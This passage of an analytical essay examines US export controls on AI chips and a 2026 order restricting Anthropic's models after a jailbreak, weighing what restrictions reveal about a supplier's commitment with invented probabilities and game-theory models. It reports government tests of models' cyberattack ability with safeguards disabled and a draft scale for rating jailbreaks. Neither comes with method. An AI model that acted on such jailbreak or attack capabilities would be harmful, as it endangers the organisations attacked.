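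The result depends heavily on the difference between 20 and 30 per cent growth in Chinese output. If output grows by 30 per cent whether or not Nvidia sells to China, as Amodei's argument implies, Nvidia's sales only add to China's total. Beijing's import limits reduce both effects, because Nvidia sells fewer chips to China and takes fewer customers from Huawei.

### What an ally could count on

Carson spoke of chips sold "abroad", which includes Poland as well as China. The GAIN AI Act was much narrower, and an ally could even have received some of the chips it kept from China. But the home-first argument applies to any foreign buyer. If a worse shortage left American companies waiting behind a Polish ministry, it would also support requiring a certificate for exports to Poland. The ministry would at least know this in advance, because a home-first policy openly makes any promise to foreign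 buyers conditional on Americans having enough chips.

Denial puts allies in a better position, because its supporters object to Poland having chips only if Poland might pass them on. Allies still have to accept conditions. Warren wants every exported chip tagged so officials can tell which country it goes to, according to Eastland. The Chip Security Act, a bill that congressional leaders want in the defence package, would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips abroad. Nvidia has announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits. A Polish data centre might get all the chips it ordered and still have to turn away Chinese customers and let American officials check where its chips are.

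Wide sale gives the seller a commercial reason to keep its promises. A customer whom Nvidia lets down may buy from a competitor next time and warn others, so Nvidia gains from being reliable and from lobbying Washington for its customers. This protects a buyer much less in a shortage, when the seller can quickly replace a lost customer, as Kress expected Nvidia to do after the November rule. Huang's argument about shaping access should also make an ally cautious, because a country that builds on American chips gives Washington more power over its chip supply.

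In his statement to the House, Huang also said that America should always have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. He made no exception for allies, so his ranking is broader than the one in the bill his company fought, although it has no legal force.

### Who has moved since November 2026

The argument shifted after a scandal at Nvidia. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang admitted an affair with the former executive but denied giving her confidential information, and said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. Lau and colleagues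 report that he resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied the board.

Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China while Huang was away. The company had once pushed for permission to sell China the stronger Blackwell chips too, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so stopping Hopper shipments was a large retreat in practice. Kress gave no reason. Nvidia may have wanted to calm Congress, or it may have seen little point in shipping more chips to a country that was refusing most of them. In his two statements to Congress after he returned, Huang did not announce that shipments would resume.

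Jensen Huang's argument for wide sale changed less than Nvidia's conduct. On 3 December he repeated to senators that the world's AI infrastructure should be built on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He left out the comparison with 5G and the warning about Huawei that he had given the House two days earlier, but he also cut other policy arguments and said more about compliance, so the omission may mean little. He made a more specific concession when he told senators that he had not seen "clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He made another when he told House members that he did not deny reports of chip smuggling, although in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

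Huang's support for putting America first may be less of a reversal than Banks took it to be, because Nvidia was already saying in 2025 that it did not deprive American customers. Huang did not support a law that would make Nvidia prove this, which would have been a real reversal.

The two senators have moved towards denial and now back the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in the revised text as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. The ban avoids a weakness of the senators' earlier bill, whose main conditions would have had no effect once the backlog cleared. The Act's certificate on American supply keeps part of the home-first idea.

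The Trump administration falls between the camps. Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell and newer chips from China while allowing sales of the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older chips needed no further restrictions now that remote access had been curtailed.

### The facts that would settle it

The dispute over home-first rules depends on whether refusing to sell a chip to China gets American buyers their chips sooner. Outsiders could work this out if Nvidia published how long American customers wait, how many cancel, and which products share memory and factory lines. If refusing the sale doesn't shorten the wait, the home-first argument gives no reason to refuse it, though someone who wants to deny chips to rivals would still want to.

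The value of denying chips to a rival depends on how much extra computing power would help it in the years before it can make enough of its own. Some testimony suggests that denial has an effect. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent would like the rule gone, so he may have exaggerated, and a setback for a commercial company is only indirect evidence about the Chinese military.

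Huang's claim about Huawei is hard to test in China, because Beijing decides how much Huawei has to compete with Nvidia. Countries that let companies choose their chip supplier would be a better test. Two such countries, Malaysia and Brazil, came under the American licence requirement in November. If their data centres turn to Huawei while similar countries without the requirement stay with Nvidia, this will support the view that refusing to sell creates competitors.

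## Two readings of a restriction: broken promise or security measure

Five days after Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Anthropic's two models, the G7 leaders had lunch in Evian with the heads of several AI companies. By then European politicians were calling the order a "kill switch", and American officials were blaming Anthropic for it. The two sides disagreed about why the government had acted and what foreign buyers should expect from American suppliers afterwards.

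### Access that a government can take back

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to a frontier model is a privilege, which the producing state can withdraw whatever a supplier has promised. They note that Anthropic switched the models off on the evening the letter arrived, interrupting tasks at some businesses that had built the models into their daily work. A government or large company needs months to choose a new supplier, so a buyer can't wait for such an order before looking for an alternative.

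The first letter exempted no country, not even allies, so a British hospital had no more right to the models than a Russian one. The American government had published no criteria for restricting a model, so buyers could not look up which model abilities, or which of their own actions, would cause another interruption. Customers usually had no remedy, because Anthropic was obeying the law.

Woodward and Rogoyski would reach the same conclusion even if every official involved had sincerely feared a cyberattack. But they worry about how access was restored. A government that can choose which users regain access to a model first can ask for something in return, such as limits on a country's cooperation with Chinese companies. A country without access may also lose its best defensive tools while attackers continue to use open-weight models or ordinary commercial accounts.

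The closest thing to a broken promise in this episode involved the European Union. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order took this away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* identifies the intended user as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the offer came from Anthropic, and there is no sign that the American government had promised the EU anything about Mythos.

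The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as the latest of several cut-offs. In October 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in 2025, has lost access to American digital services. The United States targeted a country in the first case and a person in the second, but its June order also affected buyers against whom it had no complaint. The Council still thinks a large or lasting interruption of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, is unlikely.

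The Council also believes the United States wanted to stop Chinese developers from distilling the models, and was extending to AI models the containment policy it already applied to chips. American officials have talked about the jailbreak instead. If the Council is right, the target was China rather than Europe, but that would not make Europe any less dependent. The Council's note, dated three days after the order, describes a suspension for non-US users, although Americans lost access to the models too.

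President Macron accepted part of the American argument for limiting dangerous models, but he objected to Washington setting the limits alone and keeping the best models to itself. At Evian he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and he promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners".

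### The case that allies were not the target

The Trump administration presents the order as a last resort. An official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only when that failed. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

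Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials there felt the company could have avoided export controls by taking their concerns more seriously. A person close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Most of these speakers are anonymous and all of them had a reputation to protect, so their accounts are weak evidence of who was unreasonable. But both sides say the government first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and neither describes a request to keep it running for Americans.

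In his letter, Lutnick named a danger but gave no facts to support it. Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, report that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The stated danger closely follows the regulation he relied on, so it may be more a legal formula than an explanation. A month later, according to Swift (2026) in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the restrictions rested on national security and were a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government.

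The most detailed defence of the view that allies were not the target is *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble. He asks how the government could have switched the models off for Americans as well. Export law does not obviously cover an American who uses an American model at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have required the President to declare an emergency over a threat that came largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act lets the government put defence orders first, but it is poorly suited to taking a product off the market. No agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against an unsafe drug.

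Christakis concludes that the government probably wanted the models taken offline for everyone and used the only law that could do that the same day. That law distinguishes foreign persons from Americans, so the order did too. He doubts that an order that also takes the models away from Americans was meant to single out Europe.

He criticises the order itself because, as he had already argued in public, nationality is a bad guide to danger. The order shut out a French engineer protecting a hospital but did not address an American criminal. He also criticises the secrecy, the short deadline and the failure to warn allies. In his view, the episode proves that one government can take a frontier model away from everyone, but not that it meant to cut off its allies. He adds that European authorities with a credible warning of the same kind would also have come under pressure to act.

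This argument explains the first letter better than the second, which by Anthropic's account exempted only American organisations. The law did not require Lutnick to limit the exemption in this way. If he could exempt the foreign employees of an American utility, he could probably have exempted ENISA. Perhaps the government knew the American organisations well and could check them quickly. But an allied agency could reasonably conclude that American organisations would be given priority next time too.

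The order ended quickly, which supports Christakis's reading. A government that wanted to keep the models from its allies would have had little reason to lift it once Anthropic had trained a better classifier. But pressure from American customers and security experts may also have shortened the order.

### When the fault lies in the process

Many critics object to how the government made its decision without addressing its motives. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Reddie calls export controls a blunt tool and notes that the second letter did little to answer the deeper questions.

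The German Marshall Fund's article argues that Washington and Brussels have no forum for settling such disputes before they do damage. It proposes a working group on frontier AI, building on a cybersecurity agreement that the two sides have already committed to negotiate. The older international export-control groups would be too slow, because their many members decide by consensus. The United States also has a practical reason to consult its allies, since Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply important parts of the chip industry. According to the article, controls on frontier AI probably cannot work without them.

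Under a better procedure, an ally would learn why it had lost a model and how it could regain access, but the conflict behind the decision would remain. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, describes that conflict in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. Loose controls let adversaries get the technology, while strict ones drive buyers to substitutes, which may be worse but are "better than nothing". He sees no clearly right choice between the two.

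James Lewis of CEPA, a research institute in Washington, believes the government overstated the danger from Mythos, and he expects more false alarms because American debate exaggerates the risks of AI. If he is right, the officials may have been sincere and still be unreliable. Their good faith may not reassure a buyer like the bank in Warsaw, which loses its model either way.

Woodward and Rogoyski could accept most of what Christakis says about the American government's intentions, since their own question is what it can do to a buyer. He agrees that the dependence is real. They agree with him on procedure and want producing states to publish their criteria and to keep access open for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when everyone else loses it.

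Woodward and Rogoyski differ more from Christakis over how far to generalise from what happened in June. They answer those who consider it an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. They cite the government review of new models before release, and reports that other developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. They admit that they are generalising from a single case. Christakis makes no forecast, but warns Europeans against basing their case for technological independence on a doubtful example.

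### What each reading recommends

Christakis thinks Europe should not give up American models in protest. Banks and hospitals need the strongest tools to find flaws in their systems before attackers do, and a boycott would leave them weaker. He recommends better procedures and joint investment in a shared security framework.

People who regard access as revocable differ on the remedy. The Council wants European preference in public procurement, more computing power and a European effort to develop frontier models. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investments, backed by credible trade-policy threats.

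Woodward and Rogoyski side mostly with Röttger on frontier models. They cite estimates that a single frontier model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train by late 2027, and that a cluster of 100,000 AI processors already costs $3 billion to $5 billion. A country can wait for costs to fall, because better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, which reduces it to an eighth after two years. But the leaders will have moved on by then, so a determined country can always build an old model but can't catch up by waiting.

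They therefore recommend several cheaper protections, each meant to cover weaknesses in the others.

| Protection | What a government would do | Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Seek published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies | None given | Washington may still refuse access |
| Running models at home | Build data centres for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are imported |
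| Keeping open weights | Store copies and adapt them to national languages and needs | Single-digit millions of dollars per adapted model | Developers may stop releasing new weights |
| Regional pooling | Share large data centres with other countries | None given | Members must agree on who uses them |
| Skills and testing | Train specialists and test models independently | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Specialists may move abroad |
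| Basic security | Patch software, protect passwords and monitor networks | None given | It does not replace a lost model |

Suppose a country spends $100 million on a data centre, $5 million on each of five adapted models and $30 million a year on skills and testing. Over five years this comes to

100 + (5 × 5) + (5 × 30) = $275 million,

before it replaces any chips. That is well below the estimate for a single frontier model in 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that their figures are only rough orders of magnitude, so the comparison is safer than the total.

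Woodward and Rogoyski's support for negotiated guarantees fits poorly with the rest of their argument, since a government that can override a supplier's promise may also break its own. If a guarantee fails, allies can fall back on the stored models. Woodward and Rogoyski also want allies to use their own strengths in the bargaining, such as the Dutch company ASML's leading position in the machines that print advanced chips. This would give the American government more reason to keep its guarantees, because it could lose something by breaking them.

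The stored model would be a useful but weaker substitute. In July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3, the large open-weight model, with the strongest closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choosing, and Kimi K3 used none. In a simulated company network where a full break-in took 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven.

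The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the institutes did. The tests also measured how well the models could attack, and much defensive work is easier. A bank can sort security logs, review code and decide which repairs are urgent without a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless call an older or weaker model "a floor, not parity", because attackers may have something better.

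Pooling helps small countries most, but it doesn't close the gap either. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Together they would have fewer than the roughly 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single American site. Britain has expanded its public computing for AI about tenfold in a year, but a frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's main machine, which draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, since no amount of spending guarantees it access to an American model.

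They think a country with little money should put basic security first. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They write that a pound spent on fixing these almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

The bank in Warsaw can apply the same advice on a smaller scale. It should practise switching from the closed model to a locally hosted one, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. The American president gave national security bodies similar instructions in a memorandum of June 2026, telling them to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

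### What buyers have done since June 2026

Politicians' speeches are weak evidence that buyers have changed suppliers. Spending, contracts and technical changes would be better evidence, but much of what observers cite began before the order.

The European Commission, for example, published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The package aims for an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, though the Commission had not settled how to finance it. The European Parliament had also already replaced Google's search engine with the French Qwant, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had begun moving public bodies off Microsoft. Mistral, the leading French developer, was reportedly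 in talks to raise $3.5 billion when Nolan wrote, four days after the order. The order may have made investors keener, but a fundraising of that size rarely starts within four days.

Companies had also begun to spread their risk before the order. In interviews at a Paris conference in June, Siemens, Renault, the French telecoms company Orange and the software company ChapsVision said they were already using a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Renault added that it was not yet using the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a meaningful way. Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, which is based on these interviews, says that American limits are pushing such companies to diversify faster, but it gives no figures for how much work they have moved.

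Price gives them a separate reason to diversify. Developers charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and software agents use many tokens. Orange said that Uber had spent its whole 2026 token budget in four months. If a company moves routine work from Fable 5 to a cheap open-weight model, its purchases alone would not show whether it is protecting itself against restrictions from Washington, cutting its bill or doing both.

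The German Marshall Fund's article cites decisions about Palantir, an American data-analysis company, as signs of a move towards European systems. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing Palantir with ChapsVision, and its German counterpart has also changed vendor. But the order did not affect Palantir's products, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system in a few days. Both decisions fit a wider distrust of American suppliers that was growing well before June.

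Other evidence suggests that European companies are continuing to rely on American ones. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes researchers and an industry executive who say that most European companies still choose AI mainly for performance and price. In May, the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica each signed agreements with Google on "sovereign" cloud services. The article also cites a survey by the software company Veeam, in which 83 per cent of chief executives reported pressure to introduce AI and data tools faster. The survey included no questions about the June order, so it can't show whether the order changed anyone's plans.

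The July 2026 letter from the Little Tech Association, which represents American start-up founders, includes a survey of what companies use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that nearly half of the start-ups that answered ran most of their production work on open-weight models. These companies were backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in young firms, and mostly used American hosting services or their own hardware. There is no earlier survey for comparison, so the result shows that open-weight models are popular with such firms but not that the order made them so. No published survey appears to compare foreign buyers' choices before and after June 2026.

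Governments responded directly to the order, but several tried to secure access to American models instead of replacing them. Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). The EU joined Pax Silica despite the restrictions. Axios reports that in early July the Commission still hoped to obtain Mythos and had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. This spread the Commission's risk between two developers, but both were subject to the same export law.

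Buyers may have responded to the order in ways this evidence doesn't show. Large organisations seldom replace a supplier within 18 days, and a cautious one need not cancel anything. If the bank in Warsaw keeps its contract with Anthropic, downloads an open-weight model and reserves some chips to run it, it becomes much less vulnerable to the next letter, but Anthropic's sales stay the same and no public record changes.

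## How much a restriction reveals about a supplier

Christakis and the two Surrey researchers agree on most of what happened in June 2026 but draw different lessons from it. One way to compare those lessons is to treat a restriction like a medical test. A positive result helps a doctor only if sick patients get it much more often than healthy ones. Similarly, a restriction is evidence against a supplier only if suppliers that don't mean their promises are more likely to impose it than suppliers that do.

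A supplier is committed if it will keep its promise even when that does real harm to its own interests. An uncommitted supplier delivers only as long as that suits it, though it may have been sincere when it made the promise. In the cases below, the supplier is a government that decides whether its companies may export.

### Four cases with invented numbers

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio. Here it is the probability of the event if the government is uncommitted, divided by the probability of the event if the government is committed. Multiplying someone's earlier odds that the government is uncommitted by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after the event.

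Suppose an ally thinks it equally likely that the government means its promise and that it doesn't, so the odds are 1 to 1. Chips then run short and the government restricts exports. An uncommitted government would do this in 90 per cent of shortages. A committed one would do it in 30 per cent, because some shortages are bad enough to leave its own hospitals or army without chips. The ratio is

0.9 / 0.3 = 3,

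so the odds become 3 to 1 that the government did not mean its promise, which is a probability of 75 per cent.

If the government restricts exports after a security alarm instead, the ally learns much less. A committed government might restrict exports after 60 per cent of alarms, and an uncommitted one after 80 per cent. An uncommitted government is then only 1.33 times as likely to restrict exports, so a restriction raises the probability that the government did not mean its promise from 50 to 57 per cent.

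The same method works when the government keeps supplying, but the ratio is inverted to measure support for commitment. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What happens | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | Ratio | What the ally should conclude from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction in a shortage | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3 against commitment | 75% that the promise was not meant |
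| Restriction after a security alarm | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 against | 57% that it was not meant |
| Supply continues in a shortage | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 for commitment | 87.5% that it was meant |
| Supply continues in a time of plenty | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 for | About 51% that it was meant |

The ally's conclusion also depends on how confident it was to begin with. If it had been 90 per cent sure of the government before the shortage, it would still be 75 per cent sure after the restriction.

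People who disagree about an event often disagree about one of these probabilities. Someone who thinks a committed government would restrict exports in only 20 per cent of alarms gets a ratio of 4 and an 80 per cent probability that the promise was not meant. When Christakis writes that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning, he is in effect arguing that a committed government would probably restrict exports too.

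Woodward and Rogoyski mostly make a claim about power, and the same event is far better evidence for that. The American government switched off a foreign bank's model in one evening, which shows that it could. After June 2026, a buyer could be nearly certain that the government had this power in practice, whatever a court might later say about the law, and still know little about when it would use it.

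### Why quiet years prove little

A promise is tested only when keeping it is costly. In a year of plenty the government loses nothing by allowing exports, so committed and uncommitted governments behave almost identically. With the numbers in the table, an ally would need about 63 quiet years to gain as much confidence as it gets from one shortage in which supply continued:

(0.98 / 0.95)^63 ≈ 7.

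Even this is generous, because it counts each quiet year as a fresh test.

Lenders to foreign governments have long faced a similar problem. The political scientist Michael Tomz studied three centuries of international debt and argues that a borrowing country's reputation changes when it acts against investors' expectations. *Debt Default and History*, a review of his book, lists three kinds of borrower. "Stalwarts" always pay, "fair-weather" borrowers pay in good times but not always in bad ones, and "lemons" fail to pay in bad times and sometimes in good ones. A long run of payments in good times helps a lender rule out a lemon, but the lender still can't tell a stalwart from a fair-weather borrower.

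Before June 2026, American developers had earned money for several years by selling model access to most of the world. The bank in Warsaw could conclude from this that it had not chosen an unreliable supplier. But as a buyer, the bank is in a weaker position than a lender. A lender can charge more interest if it doubts a borrower, while a buyer of model access can only pay for a backup.

### When a sincere promise stops paying

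A government can promise supply in good faith and still have a reason to break the promise later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why with the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that the government will want to protect any houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building there would have worked better because it would have left the government no later choice to make.

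In the simplest version of Kydland and Prescott's model, a government sets one policy now and another later, and people make decisions in both periods. What people do now depends on the policy they expect later. A government that plans both policies at the start takes this effect into account. A government that waits to choose the second policy ignores it, because people have already made their earlier decisions. The two methods lead to the same policy only if people's expectations don't influence their early decisions, or if those decisions don't affect the outcome. The background paper for the economists' 2004 Nobel Prize calls this the time consistency problem.

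With chips, the government promises help and later prefers to withhold it, which is the reverse of the flood plain case. Suppose the United States gains 10 units of benefit if an ally builds its data centres around American chips. In a later shortage, it could gain another 4 by keeping the ally's next shipment at home.

| | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|
| The ally builds, and the United States keeps its promise | 10 |
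| The ally builds, and the United States breaks its promise | 14 |
| The ally expects a broken promise and buys elsewhere | 0 |

Once the ally has built, the United States does better by breaking its promise. An ally that foresees this buys elsewhere, so the United States gets nothing. It would gain 10 if it could make itself unable to break the promise. It would also keep the promise if it would lose more than 4 in later sales by breaking it, but that loss is small in a shortage, when other customers are waiting.

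This can happen even when officials are sensible and honest. "It is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently," Kydland and Prescott write. Their policymaker takes the whole future into account, but nothing makes later policymakers consider how the expectation of their choices affected people earlier.

Kydland and Prescott found that a government can have reason to break its promises even in a society of identical households. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because the familiar complaints were about greedy rulers and governments that must choose between conflicting groups. A foreign buyer should expect worse, since its interests differ from those of the voters the supplying government answers to.

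Kydland and Prescott also note that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect. Even if the Biden administration's assurance about model access was sincere, it was not evidence of what the next administration would do.

### Signals that an uncommitted supplier would not send

If a supplier's good intentions are not enough, it can try to show that it will still deliver when delivery becomes costly. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can become more credible by giving up the freedom to back down. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for political leaders to show resolve. They can tie their own hands by creating a penalty, such as anger among voters, that they will face only if they fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops.

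A friendly statement barely separates committed suppliers from uncommitted ones, because anyone can issue one. Both kinds of signal have a higher likelihood ratio because an uncommitted supplier would lose too much by sending them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind, though he finds it puzzling that the same logic doesn't hold in every real case.

In the model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands carries a greater risk of war. The same advantage applies to supply. If stopping deliveries carries a large penalty, a committed supplier pays nothing as long as it delivers, while an uncommitted one expects to pay the penalty. The risk is that a supplier with tied hands must deliver or pay even in a real emergency.

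*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal by separating when the sender bears the cost from whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The last column applies this scheme to AI supply.

| Kind of signal | When the supplier pays | Does keeping the promise save the money? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Paying for a data centre in the buyer's country |
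| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the supplier gets it back | A deposit that the buyer returns after years of steady supply |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Running a backup site for the buyer every year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the supplier never pays | Damages for stopping delivery |

Quek's main example of instalment costs is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must also guard and maintain it for decades. If leaving would save money, the ally has to judge whether the United States will keep paying, so the signal includes a promise that the United States might break. A developer's offer to run servers in Warsaw for ten years has the same weakness unless closing them would be expensive.

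Quek tested how people judge each kind of signal. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility rose sharply only when the cost was high. For reducible costs, even a low-cost signal was more credible than a free one. The experiments were about conflicts between states and measured what observers believed, so they don't show which suppliers will deliver. They do suggest that a contract with a small cap on damages will reassure buyers little more than a press release would.

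In *International Institutions*, a draft that builds on Fearon, Martin (2010) stresses that signalling is different from commitment. A signal reveals what a supplier was already inclined to do, whereas a commitment changes what it will do. A commitment can therefore make continued supply a weaker test of the supplier's character. Suppose a treaty with heavy penalties makes even a reluctant government keep exporting in 60 per cent of shortages, compared with 80 per cent for a willing one. Continued supply is then only 1.33 times as likely from a willing government as from a reluctant one, so the ally learns little about which kind it is dealing with. But the ally gets its chips far more often than it would from a reluctant government without a treaty, which is usually what it wanted.

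### Chips and models as evidence

When chips are short, an American buyer goes without each chip that is exported to Warsaw. A government that allows the export must answer complaints at home, which a government that didn't mean its promise would seldom accept. Continued export of a rival good during a shortage is therefore the strongest evidence in the first table that a supplier means its promise. The ally should still check that domestic buyers wanted those particular chips, and not only newer ones.

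Continued access to a non-rival good is much weaker evidence of a supplier's commitment. Foreign use takes nothing from American users, so even an uncommitted government has little reason to stop it. Even ten years of such access would not show whether the government would keep its promises in a shortage.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, which any number of people can also use at once. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Europe also had commercial reasons, but daily use of GPS could not have reassured it that the United States would keep the signal available in a crisis, because serving Europeans on an ordinary day cost the United States nothing extra.

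Withholding model weights can reveal more about a government than cutting chip deliveries. A committed government may have to cut deliveries when there are too few chips to go round, which is why the first table gives it a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Model weights never run out, so a shortage can't excuse withholding them. Suppose that in a year without any security alarm, a government seeking influence over its allies has a 20 per cent chance of withholding weights and a committed one has a 2 per cent chance. The ratio is 10, so after a refusal, an ally that began at even odds should be 91 per cent sure that the government didn't mean its promise.

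Security is a stronger excuse for withholding model weights than for withholding chips. Nobody can recall a file that has been copied, so even a government that takes its promises seriously might refuse to let dangerous weights leave the country. Model access is easier to restore, so a brief suspension is a precaution that gives up little. Governments would readily use it whether or not they were committed to their promises, so suspending access briefly after an alarm reveals little about their commitment.

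Serving a model also takes computing capacity, which can run short. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic let subscribers on several plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after 7 July they had to use separate credits. These limits suggest the company had reason to ration the model. Its announcement did not distinguish between American and foreign subscribers. Equal treatment when capacity is limited is better evidence of a developer's commitment than open access when chips are idle, but not much better here, since foreign subscribers pay too.

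For models, the closest equivalent to the test of a chip shortage is a security alarm. A government that keeps an ally's access open during an alarm takes a risk and may be blamed for an attack. On the invented numbers above, a committed government would do this in 40 per cent of alarms and an uncommitted one in 20 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2 and a 67 per cent probability of commitment. A careless government might also keep access open, so an ally should give more credit for an exemption that took work, such as one for a list of hospitals and security agencies that officials had checked.

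### Details that change the odds

A buyer can observe much more than the fact that a government imposed a restriction. The table shows how a committed government would usually act. The further a government departs from this without a good reason, the stronger the evidence that it is not committed.

| | In a shortage | After a security alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses supply | Home and foreign buyers lose similar shares | The riskiest users do, and vetted allied defenders keep access |
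| Notice | Weeks or months | Perhaps none, with an explanation soon afterwards |
| Criteria | A published order of priority | A published level of danger |
| Duration | Until waiting times return to normal | Until the developer has repaired the fault |
| Compensation | A guaranteed place in the queue | A substitute model or help with switching |
| Proof of the reason | Figures for stocks and waiting times | Technical findings that trusted outsiders can check |

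A lack of notice counts more against a supplier in a shortage than after a security alarm. Chip shortages develop over months, so a government that stops shipments overnight has probably chosen not to warn its allies. After an alarm, a warning would give attackers time to use the model before access ended. That may explain why the June order took effect at once, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger. Anthropic says the government had provided only verbal evidence by that evening.

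A buyer should also distinguish the people an order targets from those who lose access because of it. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. The Americans' loss of access is therefore evidence of even treatment by the government only if officials expected or wanted that loss, as Christakis believes they did.

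When a government cites a shortage, an ally can compare the share of its order that was filled with the share filled for home buyers. It also needs to know whether the shortage is real. Full warehouses and short waits at home would mean that the government's stated reason was false, and few governments committed to their promises would need to invent a reason.

Published criteria would make security alarms easier to judge. Anthropic noted after the order that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four parts:

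- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

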